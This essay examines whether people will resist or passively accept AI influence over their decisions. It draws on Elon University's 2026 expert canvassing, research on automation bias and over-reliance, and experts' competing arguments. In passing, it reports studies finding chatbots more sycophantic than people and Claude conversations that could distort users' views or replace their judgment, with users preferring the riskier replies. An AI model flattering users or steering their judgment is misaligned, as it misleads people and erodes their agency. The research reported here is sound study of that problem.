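# Whether People Will Resist or Passively Accept AI Influence over Their Decisions

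## The claim, its source and the terms it needs

Passive acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the prediction that most people will let AI systems shape their decisions without questioning or resisting them. Such systems already suggest what people read and buy, answer their medical and legal questions, keep cars in lane, sort job applications and score borrowers. Many proposals for governing AI depend on people to check the systems' work, overrule their advice and appeal their decisions. If most people do none of this, those safeguards will protect very few. Psychologists have studied parts of the problem since automatic equipment became common in aircraft cockpits, but the general prediction, about most people and most decisions, is newer and much harder to test.

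Elon University in North Carolina published one statement of this claim in April 2026. Anderson and Rainie (2026) summed up several hundred pages of essays by experts in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, and reported that many of the writers expect that "many to most humans will passively accept the influence of AI systems". They added that these people "will not feel any need to be resilient". Elon's researchers told their respondents that resilience covers the inner qualities that lead people to make timely adjustments and respond well to change.

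The claim contains two predictions, one about conduct (people will go along with AI influence) and one about feeling (they will see nothing to guard against). Anderson and Rainie connect them with "thus", but the inference is weak because a person can go along with a system while disliking it, and someone who dislikes it may well feel a need for resilience, or for something stronger.

### The canvassing

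Elon calls its method a canvassing, meaning a survey of invited experts. They are not a random sample, so the percentages describe only the people who answered. This canvassing was the 52nd since 2005. According to its *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, the Imagining the Digital Future Center, which runs Elon's canvassings, wrote directly to more than 4,000 people, including AI executives, researchers and critics, government officials, scholars of resilience and members of civil society groups. It knew about half of them from its previous studies. The questionnaire was open from December 26, 2025 to February 12, 2026. At least one part of it was answered by 386 people, roughly 330 to 360 answered each multiple-choice question, and 249 wrote at least a sentence or two (Anderson and Rainie give 251).

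| What the center asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems? | Within 10 years 82%; in 10 to 20 years 13%; later, only modest change or never 5%; not sure 1% |
| How much of human activity and decisions will AI then influence, guide or control? | Nearly all 19%; most 37%; about half 24%; some but not a majority 17%; very little 1%; not sure 2% |
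| How satisfied will the majority of people be with that? | Mostly satisfied 3%; more satisfied than dissatisfied 28%; equally both 33%; more dissatisfied than satisfied 26%; mostly dissatisfied 6%; not sure 4% |
| How resilient will most people be in adjusting to it? | Very 10%; somewhat 43%; a little 36%; not at all 9%; not sure 1% |

Among respondents, 56% expect AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activity and decisions. 53% expect people to be somewhat or very resilient, while 45% expect a little resilience or none. The 56% may cover very different expectations, because the center put "influence, guide or control" into one question. A respondent who thinks an app will suggest most dinners could give the same answer as one who thinks software will decide most court cases.

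The topline table and the published summary differ slightly on satisfaction. The table's rows add up to 31% who expect more satisfaction than dissatisfaction and 32% who expect the reverse, while Anderson and Rainie give 33% and 31% in their summary. These differences of a point or two matter little, except that they reverse the order. The table is the better guide because it includes the full wording of the questions and answers.

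### What the percentages cannot show

Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and the exact response rate can't be calculated because the center encouraged them to share the link. Of the 269 respondents who gave a location, 62% were in North America. People who choose to answer a questionnaire about AI and human resilience probably have strong feelings about at least one of the two. Even in a random sample of about 350 people, chance alone could produce a gap as wide as the one in the closest result, 53% to 45%.

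A bigger difficulty is that no figure in the table measures passive acceptance, because the Imagining the Digital Future Center never polled on it. Anderson and Rainie found the theme in the essays and wrote "many", without a count. The chapter on this theme, *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, has 15 essays, out of more than 200 in the full report. Writers in other chapters express similar expectations, so the number could be higher than 15, but "many" could still mean a modest minority. Anderson and Rainie also consulted large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for suggestions about the broad themes, but made the final choices themselves.

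The wording of the essay prompt is some evidence for the theme. The center asked how people might "embrace, resist and/or struggle with" the change. Drifting along without much thought is none of these, so the writers who raised it did so on their own initiative. But the prompt also asked what new vulnerabilities might arise and what actions people must take right now, which invited warnings. In the center's summary of the chapter, its writers "fear" that most people will sit back and let AI run their lives. People may publish a fear in the hope of preventing what they fear, so it is weaker evidence of what they expect than a plain forecast would be.

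The resilience figures seem to be the closest thing to a test of the claim, but they are a poor one. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked how much resilience most people will show "in adjusting to" AI's part in their everyday lives. Someone who hands every decision to an assistant and feels fine about it has adjusted. A respondent who expects most people to do this could answer "very resilient", because people will cope without distress, or "not at all resilient", because they will have given up their own judgment. Some essayists proposed separate names for coping with change and for being able to refuse it. Rainie said in the center's press release of April 2, 2026 that the team had written its questions with individual resilience in mind, but the experts insisted on starting at the higher level of systems and institutions. The team and the respondents may therefore have had somewhat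 different ideas of what the questions were about.

One of the center's questions came closer. It listed eight dimensions of resilience, including keeping one's independent judgment while resisting manipulation by persuasive technologies, and asked what share of digitally connected people would master each. The center left the answers out of the report, explaining that the essays had not addressed those dimensions.

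The answers about satisfaction have some bearing on the second half of the claim. Only 3% of respondents chose "mostly satisfied, rarely dissatisfied", which is lower than it should be if the group had expected people to accept AI influence contentedly. Another 87% picked one of the three mixed answers. People with mixed feelings may still go along with AI influence, but this result fits less well with the idea that most people will find nothing to cope with.

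### Watching, taking advice, being subject to a decision

"Accepting AI influence" covers at least three situations, and passivity means something different in each.

When a machine does a task and a person stands by to step in, the person's job is to watch the machine. A driver whose car holds its own lane and speed has this job, and is passive if they stop looking at the road.

A person takes a machine's advice when the machine suggests something and the person decides whether to follow it. For example, someone selling a used car might ask an app for a price. A passive seller copies the figure into the advertisement without considering the car's dented door.

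A person is subject to a machine's decision when somebody else has let the machine decide about them, as when a bank's software turns down a loan application. The refusal takes effect whether the applicant accepts or rejects it, but they can contest it, which means challenging it by appeal, complaint, lawsuit or protest.

One system can put different people in different situations at once. A credit score may lead to an applicant being refused a loan, while a loan officer receives it as advice and an auditor monitors all the scores for faults. Anderson and Rainie do not separate such situations. They list hiring and loan approvals under the same heading, the loss of human agency, as people who defer to AI when they could use their own judgment. That is fair for a list of worries, but evidence needs to be separated by situation, because a pilot's failure to notice a dead gauge has no bearing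 on whether refused borrowers appeal.

### Terms for watching and for advice

Automation complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate and the consequences of a missed error warrant. Rare checking is often sensible. Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds the error if there is one, and a missed error takes an hour to repair. Checking then saves time on average if the machine errs more than once in sixty jobs. Never checking is reasonable if the machine errs once in a thousand jobs, but complacent if it errs once in ten. Seeing that someone doesn't check is therefore not enough to establish complacency. In aviation, where the term began, researchers have often used a simpler test, measuring whether people catch fewer faults when a machine does the job than when they do it by hand.

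Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice from the machine. Anyone who writes with a spell-checker has probably made both, for example by missing "form" typed for "from" because it was not underlined, or by letting the software change a colleague's surname to an ordinary word.

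Over-reliance means accepting machine output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) define the terms this way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice. Both terms describe a result, whereas automation bias describes how someone reached it. Someone who accepts output without thinking can still be right by luck. Raees and Papangelis also separate reliance, which is behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. People may have little trust in a system and use it anyway because they have to, so a poll that finds widespread distrust of AI does not show that people ignore its advice.

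A piece of advice is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or rejects it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) names each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Sound result ("correct adherence") | Under-reliance ("detrimental overriding") |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance ("detrimental adherence") | Sound result ("corrective overriding") |

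Their experiment illustrates why all four cells matter. They had 240 participants judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right three times in four. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. When those two assessments agreed, the people who could see them followed the advice more often, even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement did not predict whether the advice was right. The extra display made people more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad, though it would look like a success to anyone who saw only the top row.

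A perfectly passive person stays in the left-hand column. With this adviser, they would be right three times in four, over-rely on every wrong answer and never under-rely.

Whether deferring to a machine is foolish depends on how well the person would have done alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes judging reliance by outcome (whether this piece of advice was right) from judging it by strategy (whether the machine was more likely to be right than the person). The table judges by outcome. Suppose a dealer would price six cars in ten correctly without help, and the dealer's software gets nine in ten right. If the dealer always follows the software, nine prices will be correct and the tenth will count as over-reliance. Judged by strategy, the dealer has done nothing wrong unless there was some way to spot the bad answer. As machines improve, deference will more often be the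 sound strategy, even though some of the advice will still be wrong. Part of the disagreement over passive acceptance is probably about which standard to use.

Rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice need not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) deals with ASHAs, community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer from the chatbot falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Over-reliance is the worse error there, though under-reliance could be worse for somebody who has no supervisor to ask.

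Reliance is also hard to measure, because someone who had already settled on the price the app suggests agrees with the app but may not have relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by recording the person's own answer before showing the advice, a scheme that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts. They count over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for the machine's wrong one. This separates reliance from agreement more clearly, but it forces everyone to form a view before they see the advice, which a passive person would not do. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design like this and 20 tested novices. Sequential experiments may therefore understate how much people rely on AI when nobody makes them think first.

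*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the accept-or-reject scheme also developed alongside systems that return one discrete answer. A chatbot's reply can run to several paragraphs, and the table has no cell for a reader who uses one sentence, discards the next and absorbs a third without noticing.

### Terms for doing nothing

The table does not cover a borrower who is refused a loan. If that borrower does nothing, they may think the decision was fair. Researchers have named two other possible explanations.

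Learned helplessness means failing to act after experience has taught that one's actions do not affect the outcome, even when they now would. The term comes from work with laboratory animals. *From helplessness to controllability* describes dogs that received shocks they could not stop and were later put in a box where they could end the shocks by jumping a small hurdle. Most of them never learned to do it. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, another review of this research, also includes in its definition that control might still be possible. The term therefore fits a borrower who has lost three appeals elsewhere and does not try a fourth at a bank that would have listened, but not a borrower whose bank hears no appeals.

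Resignation means disliking an arrangement but putting up with it because resistance seems pointless. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow describe it in people who want control over the information companies hold about them but feel unable to get it. They consider resignation a rational response and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. *When the future feels foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) extends the idea to adolescents' everyday use of AI. Unlike people with learned helplessness, who are wrong about what they could achieve, resigned people may be right.

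The center's summary of its chapter on complacency describes both contentment, as a "happy addiction" to AI, and resignation, in people who give in "with a despondent shrug". Only the contented people fit the claim that people will feel no need to be resilient. The resigned people have noticed something they dislike, and their inaction is weak evidence of what they would do if an appeal took five minutes and sometimes worked.

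## The case that most people will accept AI guidance

Experts who expect most people to go along with AI disagree about why. Some think people won't care to make the effort of questioning a machine. Others believe people won't notice its influence, will notice but do nothing, or will be unable to refuse it. The essays in Elon's 2026 report often don't distinguish between these reasons, though each implies a different remedy.

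### Effort

In the late 1940s the linguist George Zipf popularized the principle of least effort, the idea that people put as little work into a task as they can. Naomi Baron, a professor emerita of linguistics, applies it to AI in her essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, along with the more recent idea that people are "cognitive misers" who think as little as they can. She points out that people seldom read web pages to the end and rarely check what a search turns up. She sees them treating AI the same way when they believe a chatbot's answers, send the emails it drafts with few changes, and let it do research they once did themselves.

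Bronwyn Williams, a partner at a consultancy in Johannesburg, goes further in a much shorter essay. She expects people to accept AI's part in their decisions and "even happily surrender", because "Given a choice they choose no choice." Baron's cognitive miser would presumably still want the right answer if finding it took no effort, but the people Williams describes would rather not decide at all, so a quicker way of checking advice would be of little use to them.

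Alan Inouye, a longtime leader at the American Library Association, expects a large majority of people to depend on AI as passively as drivers depend on satellite navigation. Drivers who planned a route on a paper map compared alternatives, thought about traffic and learned something about the area by accident. Now, he writes, people "just do as they are told". Inouye grants that AI's information is usually accurate and saves time. This strengthens his case, because people will seldom have reason to regret deferring to a tool that is usually right. He also expects "a small majority of us" to keep up their mental abilities by conscious effort, which is hard to reconcile with a large majority becoming passive. He may have meant a small minority.

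### Influence that nobody notices

Kevin Taglang, an editor at the Benton Foundation, predicts little resistance to AI because users will be "blissfully unaware of the invasion". He expects AI to spread through search engines, social media, recommendations and health apps, just as computers have spread into nearly everything over the past 20 or 30 years without most people paying much attention.

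Frank Kaufmann, who heads the Twelve Gates Foundation, illustrates the point with a dialogue in which he asks a man named Curt whether AI has changed his life. Curt says it hasn't, and that he can't talk because he has to tell his daughter that the boots he ordered for her baby have arrived. Asked why he chose those boots, Curt says he doesn't know, but that there was an ad for them in his email and the same ad in his birdseed delivery. Kaufmann thinks AI plays a huge role in Curt's decisions, though Curt would deny it.

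The rest of the dialogue complicates the argument. Curt's sister keeps nagging him about watching baseball clips on TikTok, to no effect. Then he goes to a real game and misses a double play because he is looking at his phone. The friend beside him points this out, and Curt starts turning the phone off for two hours a day. He resists once he sees the problem, as the argument from invisibility requires, but his sister had been telling him about it all along. He changed his mind because he lost something he cared about. A notice that an algorithm had picked the boot advertisement would probably have as little effect as his sister's nagging.

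Baron describes how people can also stop noticing AI through what sociologists call "domestication," the process by which a household comes to take a new machine for granted. Nobody deliberates about whether to put dirty socks in the washing machine, and she expects AI to become just as routine. Telling people that AI is involved might help Taglang's users, who never knew, but it would do little for people who knew and have stopped thinking about it. Kaufmann expects domestication to be quick, with passengers finding a self-driving taxi odd once or twice and then going back to looking for the cheapest ride.

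### Inertia and the despondent shrug

An anonymous law professor from the San Francisco Bay Area thinks that most people will do nothing even if they know that AI is affecting them, because "Inertia is the most powerful force in human affairs." The professor had just bought a toaster, had not read the instructions, and was not sure whether they were already in the trash. If the toaster broke, the professor would look up the answer online and might not notice whether a person or an AI had written it.

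The professor also estimates that in ten years, perhaps half of those who are now 12 to 25 will be engaged with AI issues, along with less than a quarter of the middle-aged and less than a tenth of the elderly. Few of the essays are this specific, and a pollster could check the estimates in 2036. But they rest on weak evidence from two family reunions a year, attended by people somewhat above the American median in income and education. The professor also assumes that AI will remain a small or unnoticeable part of life, and admits that the estimates are too low if it doesn't.

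The toaster example supports a narrower claim than the one about human affairs, because a toaster's owner would act if it stopped working. The owner can smell burning toast, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by software may never learn of the mistake. It is also reasonable, and fairly safe, to throw away a toaster's manual because engineers and safety inspectors have already dealt with the dangerous faults.

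Rosalie Day, who co-founded a company that provides digital tools for clinical research, expects people to accept AI out of resignation, rather than the inertia in the professor's toaster example. Most people, she writes, "will respond with a despondent shrug", and future generations may accept displacement by AI as their lot in life. Her main example is the software that employers have used for two decades to rank job applicants. She says that no human ever questioned how it worked, but she also reports that "we discovered" its bias toward people with conventional careers, so someone must have questioned it. Day calls the desire for fair treatment one of our most human attributes. If she is right, some resigned people may stop accepting AI's influence once they think a system has cheated them.

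Jamais Cascio, a futurist, predicts "a world of getting by", in which entertainment and good-enough results lead most people to accept AI and carry on with their lives. He compares AI to internet advertising, which irritates nearly everyone but which most people put up with. A minority install ad blockers, and companies try to get around them. Cascio can imagine a backlash against AI, but after thirty years of forecasting he has learned not to count on changes in human nature. He has more hope that someone will build AI with most of the benefits and far fewer of the drawbacks. If so, people may tolerate bad tools only until better ones are available.

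### No way to refuse

People may also accept AI guidance because they have no way to opt out. Sue Phillips, a former head of the Unitarian Universalist Church, wrote in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report that most people "will not have any choice about the majority of ways" AI enters their lives, because it already fuels most of their interactions with the world.

According to Livingstone (2026), a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, people come to use AI partly because companies build it into services they already rely on, such as search engines and spreadsheets, and make it "not optional". Schools, health services and government offices have to do more with less money, so they adopt AI without enough attention to procurement rules, legal compliance or liability. As a result, someone who avoids commercial chatbots may still encounter one when booking a doctor's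 appointment. Livingstone also attributes adoption to a public that is curious and "a bit charmed" by AI, so even in her account some of it is voluntary.

Employers can also take away the choice of whether to use AI. John Laudun, who teaches at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, says in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report that ordinary people are "knuckling under to the pressures of the job market". An employee who uses an AI assistant because the boss requires it may look as compliant as one who loves using it.

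This argument is strongest when a machine makes decisions about someone. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), an essay by an ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, recounts a case that the news organization ProPublica reported. Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and more than halfway through a 20-year prison sentence in Louisiana when officials wrote to tell him that he could no longer have a parole hearing. The state had developed a risk score to identify which released prisoners most needed help, such as addiction counseling. In 2024 it made the score the only test of who gets a hearing, so Alexander's clean disciplinary record in prison did not count. He said officials told him he could do nothing to change the score. The program was much simpler than a modern chatbot, but he had just as little room to object.

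Lack of choice explains much less about why people would accept AI advice. People may be unable to remove the AI summary from a page of search results, but they can scroll past it, or read it and disbelieve it. Phillips is describing how AI reaches people, but most of them can still ignore much of it.

### What each argument predicts

The four arguments differ on what would change people's behavior. The table separates inertia from resignation because people who haven't got around to acting need something different from people who have given up.

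| Why people go along | What should change that | What should make little difference | How they probably feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Quicker ways to check | A notice that AI is involved | Content |
| Invisibility | A notice that AI is involved | Quicker ways to check advice they don't know they are getting | Nothing in particular |
| Inertia | A failure they can't ignore, or a safer default setting | More information | Indifferent |
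| Resignation | An appeal or alternative that visibly works | More proof that the system is bad | Unhappy |
| Lack of choice | A right to refuse, or a service without AI | Notices and quicker checks | Anything from content to furious |

The prediction about effort is the easiest to quantify. If a check takes one minute and a repair takes an hour, checking saves time only when more than one job in sixty contains an error. If a better design cuts the check to ten seconds, that threshold falls to one in 360. Someone who skips checks to save effort should therefore do more of them after the redesign. Alexander would gain nothing from it, because he already knew about his score and could have verified every figure behind it and still not been given a hearing.

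Mark Schaefer, a marketing strategist, expects people to comply contentedly. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report, he says that people won't necessarily need resilience to be happy and "will simply need to comply".

Most people who go along with AI probably have more than one reason, which makes it hard to tell why a remedy failed. Suppose a bank starts telling refused applicants that software made the decision, and no more of them appeal than before. They may have already known. Or they may have learned it from the notice but thought an appeal would take all day, or that the bank would ignore it. To tell these explanations apart, the bank would have to try the notice and an easier appeal separately and together.

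### The 2023 canvassing

*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) describes an earlier canvassing by the Pew Research Center and Elon University that seems to support the case for passive acceptance. The canvassing asked whether, by 2035, the design of AI systems will make it easy for people to control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

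The question was about what designers will build, not whether people will tolerate it. A respondent who expected huge public protests that companies would ignore should have answered no, and one who expected excellent controls that nobody would bother to use should have answered yes. The 2026 canvassing also produced a figure of 56%, but that is a coincidence, because the questions were different. The earlier canvassing closed in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its respondents had little experience of the chatbots that many people now consult.

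The written answers are more useful than the percentages because they show why people answered no. Anderson and Rainie found that some of these respondents thought powerful companies and governments have little incentive to give people control. Others wrote that people value convenience and have mostly declined to take control when they had the chance. The 56% therefore includes both respondents who thought people lack a choice and respondents who thought people had chosen not to take control.

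Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, made the argument from effort there three years before Baron did. He recalled that in the 1990s people learned to write careful queries to search databases on CD-ROM, whereas now they shout a question at a speaker and accept most of what comes back. Users can override a search's default settings, but Jones says "all evidence shows they don't", without citing any. Heather Roff, a researcher on military technology, referred more specifically to human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and concluded that people "become pretty lazy" about staying vigilant. That research may have little bearing on a man buying boots, however, because vigilance is the job of someone who watches a machine.

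### Small choices that add up

*Offloading Ourselves* makes a version of the argument from effort that doesn't assume people are lazy. Brian Boyd was the principal writer of the essay, which comes from a 19-member council that includes philosophers, theologians, engineers and lawyers. The essay argues that whenever a busy person decides whether to use AI for a task, the benefit looks far greater than the drawbacks. Each decision may be sensible, but "Only in retrospect do the drops of water become a flood". An unnamed computer scientist in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report also predicts that each individual will go on making "the myopic choice to rely on AI".

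A pastor who lets a chatbot draft one sermon in a bad week loses almost nothing, but after two hundred such weeks may find it hard to write one alone. To prevent this, the pastor would need a rule, such as writing every other sermon unaided, and would have to keep to it even in weeks when it seemed pointless. Quicker checking won't help, because there may be nothing wrong with any of the sermons. A notice that AI was used won't help either, because the pastor already knows that.

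The essay's own example suggests that people can notice the gradual harm. The poet Meghan O'Rourke, who has a chronic illness, found at first that ChatGPT restored her sense of agency by helping her manage work and daily life. As she relied on it more and it learned to imitate her style, she began to feel that she was the derivative one, and she wrote about this in the *New York Times*. But professional writers are probably quicker than most people to notice that their prose is no longer their own.

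The New Atlantis essay describes the loss of skill from relying on satellite navigation as a trade-off "almost all of us accept". It adds that people who are uneasy about AI may not know what to do except wait for the feeling to fade. The essay is a moral inquiry and doesn't estimate how many people will give in. Nor does it treat this outcome as inevitable. It quotes the tenant farmer in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, who reasons that people made the bad thing that is ruining him, so people can change it.

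### Reasoning from phones and maps

Most of the case rests on analogy. Day writes that people are responding to AI much as they did to mobile phones, with "passive acceptance". Nancy Berlinger, who discusses the council's essay in The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, lists the telephone, radio, television, the internet, email, smartphones and social media as technologies after which there was no going back. These all caught on, and a list that leaves out the technologies people rejected will always make acceptance look inevitable. People can also keep a device without letting it direct their decisions, since nearly everyone kept the telephone but few people do whatever a caller tells them.

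Satellite navigation is a better comparison because it gives advice. But drivers choose their own destination, and they usually find out within minutes if the route is bad. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to sign a lease may not discover a mistake for a year. That delay might make people more careful, or they might go on trusting the chatbot because nothing seems to have gone wrong. The comparison doesn't show which is more likely, and it is even weaker for people like Alexander, who never asked for advice.

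Of the 15 writers in the chapter on complacency, only Maggie Jackson, who has written two books on attention and uncertainty, identifies particular studies. One, from MIT, found that students who used language models wrote similar, middling prose that they didn't really remember or value. Another, from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, found popular models 50% more sycophantic than people, meaning more inclined to agree and flatter. Both studies concern AI's effects on its users, but neither measured how often people reject its advice. Adam Clayton Powell III mentions "recent studies" without naming them and relies mostly on anecdotes. In one, a young lawyer returned within minutes with an analysis of a law she hadn't had time to read. She had clearly relied too much on AI and missed obvious errors in the analysis, but her boss noticed. The center had asked its experts for their expectations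 and advice, so the shortage of citations is understandable, but it means the essays together add little to the evidence.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which the council cites, analyzes 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that an exchange could distort users' view of reality, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. It found a severe risk of this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. According to The New Atlantis, milder cases made up about one in 60. The severe rate is low, but it is per conversation, and someone who talks to a chatbot three times a day has about 1,100 conversations a year. The rates were also substantially higher for personal subjects such as relationships. Some users let Claude write an entire sensitive message to someone in their lives and apparently sent it word for word.

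*Who's in Charge?* also found that the risk grew over time and that users rated conversations more highly when the risk was greater. Both findings fit the case for passive acceptance better. On that evidence, the happy surrender Williams describes fits these users better than Day's despondent shrug. But they had all chosen to use a chatbot, and they were rating how much they liked its replies. The study also doesn't count people who accept ordinary advice about a recipe or a spreadsheet without thinking, which is most of what Baron and Inouye have in mind.

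## The case that people will resist, adapt or delegate sensibly

Christopher Riley, who runs the Data Transfer Initiative, directly disputes the prediction of passive acceptance in his essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center. He expects plenty of people to trust AI's outputs without second-guessing them, but he thinks they will be a minority. Other writers in the same report offer rival views without disputing how many people are passive now. Some expect resistance to come later or think people will learn from their mistakes, while others believe that going along with a good machine is usually wise.

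### Resistance may come late

Maggie Jackson calls complacency the biggest danger of the coming years, but she also considers it typical of any new technology. She says people adopt a technology without much thought at first, and public debate matures and use becomes more deliberate only later. If so, anyone who studies chatbot users now sees them at their most passive. She already sees some pushback. Universities are returning to oral exams and to pen and paper, and some designers are adding small obstacles that slow users down. In one study she mentions, new users of a meditation app preferred a version that required tutorials over one that let them start at once.

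These are weak signs of resistance by users. A university brings back handwritten exams because it expects students to use AI if they can, so the exams are also evidence of how readily students accept it. People who want to learn to meditate may like a tutorial and still hate being slowed down when they ask a chatbot for a recipe. Smartphones are better evidence for Jackson's timetable. Henning Schulzrinne, a computer scientist at Columbia University, notes that schools have started to restrict phones for the whole school day. These restrictions came well over a decade after smartphones became common.

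Schulzrinne thinks societies have always limited technology through manners, personal choice and keeping some places free of it. Such limits can work without much willpower, because pupils whose school locks up their phones don't have to decide whether to use them. But he expects education with little AI to become a luxury for students at highly selective institutions. He also thinks most people interested in communities that strictly regulate technology, such as the Amish, will go no further than wishing they could join.

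Greg Sherwin, who teaches at Singularity University, predicts that some people will form "analog communities" of "dumb homes" and live mostly without digital technology. He expects women to lead many of them, and thinks the movement could grow as large as the counterculture of the 1960s. But the rest of his essay fits the case for passive acceptance. He expects people to let AI make decisions about their coworkers, local politics and families, while only small pockets of "deviants" question its summaries. Anyone who makes a big decision without AI may face some stigma as a "non-optimizer".

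Maja Vujovic, a book editor in Belgrade, is one of the few who predict resistance from the public at large. She writes that public distrust and resistance "will be epic" even if governments use AI to run identity records, money, health care and elections and nothing goes wrong. She expects an informal system of cash, aliases and off-grid homes to grow up beside the official one, to complement rather than oppose it. The same person could file taxes through the government's AI and pay the plumber in cash. A count of registered users would then show almost complete acceptance despite the resistance.

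Much resistance may be quiet in this way. Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation at the University of Southern Denmark, expects people to refuse certain tools, demand that a human review decisions, and keep AI out of some classrooms and courts. He suspects some will do so to protect their status as experts. Kevin Yee, who directs a teaching center at the University of Central Florida, already sees at least as many faculty members resisting AI as embracing it. But he compares the resisters to the slow adopters of earlier technologies and expects colleagues to win some of them over.

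Jamais Cascio expects most people to put up with AI but thinks a backlash is possible. He thinks flattering chatbots, "AI girlfriends" and visible damage to people's thinking might anger enough people to make them act, or bad publicity might reduce funding for intrusive organizations. Mark Schaefer expects no significant backlash, because people also worried about smartphones and now depend on them.

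These writers' arguments don't require most people to resist. A minority can change the systems that everyone else uses, even though its resistance wouldn't disprove a prediction about most people. John Smart, who heads the Acceleration Studies Foundation, cites research reporting that no government has withstood a nonviolent movement that mobilized 3.5% of the population. He expects personal AI systems to make such movements easier by boycotting a corrupt company or sending legal arguments to a regulator while their owners sleep. Those owners would be delegating their resistance to AI, and the comparison with past movements is doubtful. Governments probably gave way partly because so many people were willing to take risks in public, and a regulator that receives a million letters from software may use software to sort them.

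### Adaptation, and how it can resemble surrender

Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, describes a cycle in which people build tools to solve problems, the tools create new problems, and people build more tools in response. He grants that this is messy and uneven, but he thinks resilience and wisdom usually come from experience, so no society can work out in advance how to handle a new technology. On this view, passivity in the early years isn't alarming, because people haven't yet made the mistakes they will learn from.

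Valerie Bock, a consultant, remembers that her high school made her show she could use a slide rule before she could bring in a calculator. Calculators and spreadsheets then spread everywhere, and she believes calculations are far more reliable as a result. The philosopher Russell Blackford says people tend to use a technology selectively, for their own purposes and often in ways its designers never intended. They may therefore keep a good deal of control without resisting the technology.

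People can learn from experience only if they find out when they were wrong. An accountant who mistypes a figure into a calculator will often discover it when the books don't balance. A parent who follows a chatbot's advice about a shy child will never know how the child would have done otherwise. The calculator is therefore an encouraging precedent only for uses of AI where people can discover their mistakes.

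Mícheál Ó Foghlú, an engineering director at Google, expects people, as a social species, to lean on one another as they work out how to live with AI, and children to adapt fastest. A parent who follows a chatbot's advice can't find out what would have happened otherwise, but a hundred parents who compare notes might notice that the advice often goes badly. This requires parents to keep talking to one another, and Sherwin expects people used to dealing with others through screens to become more apprehensive about approaching anyone. If each parent takes the problem back to the same chatbot instead, none of them will see the pattern.

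The science fiction writer David Brin relies less on ordinary people learning. He points out that lawyers, businesses and scientists expose one another's errors because they compete, and he thinks AI systems could hold each other accountable in the same way. A client in court doesn't have to spot the flaw in the other side's argument, because the client's lawyer has a strong incentive to find it. If rival AI systems exposed each other's errors like this, most people could be fairly passive and come to little harm.

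But Brin's proposal, like a courtroom, needs a judge who can tell which of two AI systems is right. Competition helps only if systems win by being accurate. The chatbot users in *Who's in Charge?* preferred the riskier conversations, so companies that compete for ratings might make the problem worse.

Rehn accepts that people will adapt ("Humans adapt to anything") but doubts that this is good news. He thinks the most common response to overwhelming change is "cognitive triage", in which people save their attention for a few things and stop thinking about the rest. He considers this the most dangerous kind of resilience, one that "looks like stability but is actually surrender". His example is an employee who lets AI write the email, then the report, then the performance review, and then the reasons for the decision, until the job consists of clicking "approve" on systems the employee no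 longer understands. Meanwhile, the work still gets done and everyone admires the productivity.

Matthew Agustin, of the Responsible Innovation Lab, sees the same thing in institutions. He mentions public officials who used to make decisions and now deal only with the exceptions a system sends them. Decisions get faster and work runs more smoothly, so people can easily take the change for successful adaptation.

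The usual measures of performance don't show whether Thierer or Rehn is right. A manager who reads fifty good reports and approves them produces the same record as one who approves them unread. To tell them apart, the company would have to slip in a bad report, or switch the system off for a week and see what the manager can still do. Rehn considers triage necessary but wants people to know when it has become abdication, which a manager who never reads the reports is probably the least likely to notice.

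Thierer's appeal to history has another weakness. Jaak Tepandi, an Estonian computer scientist, sees no reason to think people will adapt to AI differently from how they adapted to earlier challenges. But he warns that although adaptation mostly made humanity stronger in the past, it may not do so with AI.

### When following the machine is good judgment

Rehn's employee has given up something valuable only if thinking about the reports would have improved them. Otherwise, following the system is sensible, as it was for the car dealer whose software set more accurate prices.

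Overruling a good adviser correctly is harder than it seems. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system whether each delivery will arrive by Friday, and the system is right nine times in ten. When she overrules it, she is right only if it was wrong, so overruling improves her record only if more than half of the answers she rejects are wrong. Since only one answer in ten is wrong, she has to pick out answers that are wrong more than five times as often as usual. She can do this if she has seen the delivery truck broken down on the highway, but probably not if she has a bad feeling about the weather.

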